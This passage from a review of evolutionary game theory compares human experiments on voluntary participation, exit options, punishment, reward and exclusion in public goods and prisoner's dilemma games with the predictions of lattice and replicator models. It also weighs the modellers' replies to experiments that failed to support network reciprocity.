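A population can cycle between strategies even if its members do not copy whoever earned more, so a cycle in the laboratory does not confirm the copying rule. The evidence for cycles is also mixed. Wang and colleagues note that Cason and co-workers found clear cycles in similar games when players could change their choice at any time, but little or no cycling when the game was played in separate rounds.

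### Experiments that measured only the mixture

In the rock-paper-scissors experiment, the average frequencies gave no hint of a cycle. This matters for a second test of volunteering, which Szolnoki and colleagues describe in their 2014 review. Ninety students at Wenzhou University played repeated public goods games in groups of five and could stay out for a payoff σ. The published result is the average share of each choice over time. The last column below gives what the replicator equation predicts for a large well-mixed population:

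| σ | r | Most common choice | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | Defecting | Cycle, with 46% loners at the balanced point |
| 1.5 | 3 | Staying out | Cycle, with 46% loners at the balanced point |
| 2.5 | 3 | Staying out, by a wider margin | Everybody stays out |
| 2.5 | 6 | Cooperating | Everybody cooperates |

All three choices persisted at every setting. Szolnoki and colleagues conclude that coexistence is more widespread in people than in theory, perhaps because of emotions and limited rationality. Two of the settings have no cycle to sustain the mixture. At σ = 2.5 and r = 3, a loner earns more than a member of a fully cooperative group, and at r = 6, a group of five faces no dilemma. The persistence of all three choices in these settings suggests that people experiment, make mistakes or differ in their preferences, and the same causes could produce the mixture in the other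 two settings.

The review also treats the rise in loners with σ as expected. In the well-mixed equations, however, σ does not affect the loners' share while the cycle lasts. The Wenzhou data therefore show coexistence and a sensible response to incentives, but they are not a test of the order in which people switch strategies.

The experiment on leaving a game has the same limit. Haesevoets, Bostyn and colleagues (2018), in *Decision making in the prisoner's dilemma game*, added an exit option to a two-player game. According to Shen and colleagues, exiting replaced defection. Cooperation became more frequent among the players who stayed but less frequent overall, because many left. Shen and colleagues see the replacement of defectors as consistent with their model of exiters. It fits one link of the loop, in which exiting beats defecting, but doesn't show whether cooperators then displace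 those who exit. Haesevoets and colleagues also found that the benefit of an exit option depended strongly on the payoffs, including the size of the endowment and how far the players' interests conflicted.

People also leave for reasons that the models omit. In the public goods experiment in *Better stuck together or free to go?*, many participants left a partnership because they feared exploitation or expected their partner to leave first. Higher barriers to exit led to higher welfare. Nosenzo and Tufano (2015), in *Entry or Exit?*, point out that voluntary participation can help cooperation by letting like-minded people find one another or by letting members threaten to leave; neither of these requires a cycle.

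No experiment seems to have tested hedging. Guo and colleagues relied on simulations and equations. An experiment could present participants with a majority of hedgers, as Semmann and colleagues did with loners, and test whether they turn to plain cooperation. It might well fail earlier, because participants who study the payoff table have no reason to start hedging. Simulated players hedge only because they copy successful neighbours without comparing the options.

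### Experiments with punishment, reward and exclusion

Most experiments on sanctions measure contributions. They can test whether sanctions reduce defection, which is one step in a cycle, but they rarely track whether second-order free-riders then displace the people who sanction.

The first link often holds. Perc and colleagues summarize the standard result that contributions to a repeated public goods game fall over time without punishment and rise with it. Many participants pay to punish others, mostly low contributors.

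The effect of punishment varies between societies. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), reviewed by Perc and colleagues, compared 16 groups of participants around the world. In some places, people also punished high contributors, which could stop punishment from deterring defectors. Punishing high contributors was more common where norms of civic cooperation and the rule of law were weak. This supports the assumption in models of antisocial punishment that some people punish cooperators. The experiment did not test whether a layer of plain defectors protects cooperators, as it does on the lattice.

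Fines also don't need to be heavy. In *If Cooperation Is Likely Punish Mildly*, Jiang, Perc and Szolnoki (2013) had 320 students play the snowdrift game in groups of five. In this game, a player who meets a defector still does better by cooperating. Only cooperators could punish, and they paid no more to impose a severe fine than a mild one. The severe fine had a clear advantage only where cooperation was very unlikely without punishment.

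A much larger study, *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025), suggests that no single experiment can settle whether punishment helps. It varied 14 features of the game together, including group size, length, communication and the cost of punishing, and compared each sampled design with and without punishment. Punishment raised contributions fairly consistently, but its effect on earnings ranged from large gains to large losses depending on the setting. The lattice models also give different outcomes at different costs and fines, although they leave out most of these features, including communication.

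Rewards do better when the same people meet repeatedly. In the 2009 experiment by Rand, Dreber and colleagues, participants knew who had done what in earlier rounds. Rewards kept contributions up as well as punishment did and gave the groups higher total earnings. Perc and colleagues add that rewards can sustain cooperation even in very large groups where each player can receive a reward from only one or two others.

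Anonymous rewards have been less effective. *Reputation effects drive the joint evolution of cooperation and social rewarding* cites an experiment by Sefton and colleagues in which rewards raised cooperation only temporarily. It also cites Vyrastekova and van Soest, who found that rewards worked only if the recipient gained more than the giver paid. Their result matches the lattice model, in which rewarders have no advantage over defectors on a straight border when the two amounts are equal.

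*Which is the ideal sanction for cooperation?* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment with 280 students in public goods games where third parties could punish, reward or do both. Cooperation rose greatly when both sanctions were available. In the lattice model, players who both punish and reward had little advantage, but sanctioning lowered their own payoffs while they competed with everyone else. The third parties in the experiment were not contributors, so this result does not contradict the model.

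Solda and Villeval found that people also excluded the least cooperative members of their group, although a purely self-interested player would not. Exclusion raised cooperation when the excluded could return quickly and when the group had chosen the length of the exclusion. A quick return also limited retaliation. In the basic models, by contrast, an excluded defector cannot retaliate and changes strategy only by copying a neighbour.

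### Do people copy neighbours who earn more?

The most serious objection to applying the lattice simulations to people is that many of their cycles depend on cooperators clustering and players copying successful neighbours. If people do neither, the corresponding phase diagrams may not describe human groups.

In *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* (2010), Grujić, Fosco and colleagues had 169 students in Madrid play a prisoner's dilemma, each with eight neighbours on a square lattice. *A quantitative description of the transition between intuitive altruism and rational deliberation* (2018), a later analysis of the data, explains that the team chose the weak version of the game to favour cooperation as much as possible. Cooperation still declined to a low level. Many participants nearly always defected, a few nearly always cooperated, and a large group decided whether to cooperate based on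 what their neighbours had done.

The clearest evidence against the copying rule comes from an experiment with 400 players. *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* (Grujić, Röhl and colleagues, 2012) compared 15 groups on fixed lattices with 10 groups in which players' neighbours changed after every interaction. Players changed their choices in much the same way in both settings, although the fixed lattices should have had more cooperation if clustering protected cooperators. Their behaviour also differed from the popular copying rules that promote cooperation in simulations.

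Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues (2012) found no more cooperation on a more realistic network, with a few highly connected hubs, than on a lattice, although simulations predict a large difference. Li, Jusup and colleagues (2018) then added peer punishment to simple networks of people. According to Shen and colleagues, punishment did not change the level of cooperation, and the other benefits of the network diminished. In the simulations, by contrast, peer punishers can eliminate defectors on a lattice.

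Other experiments do find that behaviour spreads between people. Bond (2019), in *Low-cost, high-impact altruistic punishment promotes cooperation cascades in human social networks*, found that cooperation passed from person to person in all versions of his game, and spread further and lasted longer when punishment was cheap and strong. This could be copying, but people may also have cooperated because others had cooperated with them, which involves no comparison of payoffs.

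Two recent studies also suggest that people consider whom they are dealing with. *Evidence of direct and indirect reciprocity in network-structured economic games* (Redhead, Gervais and colleagues, 2024) reports a strong tendency towards exploitation and punishment within pairs among 496 people in four rural Colombian communities. *Punishment is slower than cooperation or defection in online network games* (Dewey, Ando and colleagues, 2024) reports that players took longer to punish than to cooperate or defect. In the lattice models, by contrast, a player acquires a punishing strategy in the same way as any other and applies it to every defector.

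### The modellers' reply

Szolnoki and Perc acknowledged in 2013 that large experiments with people had failed to support network reciprocity. Modellers do not deny these results, and their replies concern what the experiments could have detected.

The payoffs in the failed experiments may have been too unfavourable to cooperation. Perc and colleagues point out that most of these experiments did not meet the condition b/c > k from the first section, and that later experiments found stable cooperation on fixed networks only when they met it. This is a good answer to the claim that networks never affect people's cooperation, but it supports the lattice results less, because the condition applies to weak selection and not to the noise levels in the phase diagrams.

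Another reply is that laboratory populations are too small. *Prediction of social dilemmas in networked populations via graph neural networks* (2024) describes an experiment with 49 students who played for 50 rounds on a seven by seven lattice. The smallest grids in Szolnoki and Perc's simulations held almost a thousand times as many players as the Madrid lattice. The cycle with pool punishers can fail to form even among 150,000 simulated players, so its absence among 49 or 169 people would not prove anything.

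But grid size cannot explain the whole failure, because the disputed experiments involved only cooperation and defection, and simulations of such games are much less sensitive to it. Moreover, a pattern that needs 150,000 players and thousands of rounds cannot be confirmed in a laboratory, and it may never have time to form in a real community.

A third reply, *How costly punishment, diversity, and density of connectivity influence cooperation*, disputes Gracia-Lázaro's conclusion using new simulations of 625 players over up to 1,000 rounds, compared with 50 to 70 in the experiment. In the model, variation in the network favoured cooperation only when combined with fewer connections. However, the model assumes that players copy those they are connected to, which the experiments called into question.

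Networks support cooperation more reliably when people can choose their partners. In an experiment that Perc and colleagues review, 30% of pairs could make or break their connection in each round. Cooperation stayed stable there, but declined on fixed networks and in well-mixed groups. This seems to be mainly because defectors were willing to try cooperating to attract new partners, even when all their neighbours were defecting. Players who only copied their neighbours could not have made that switch.
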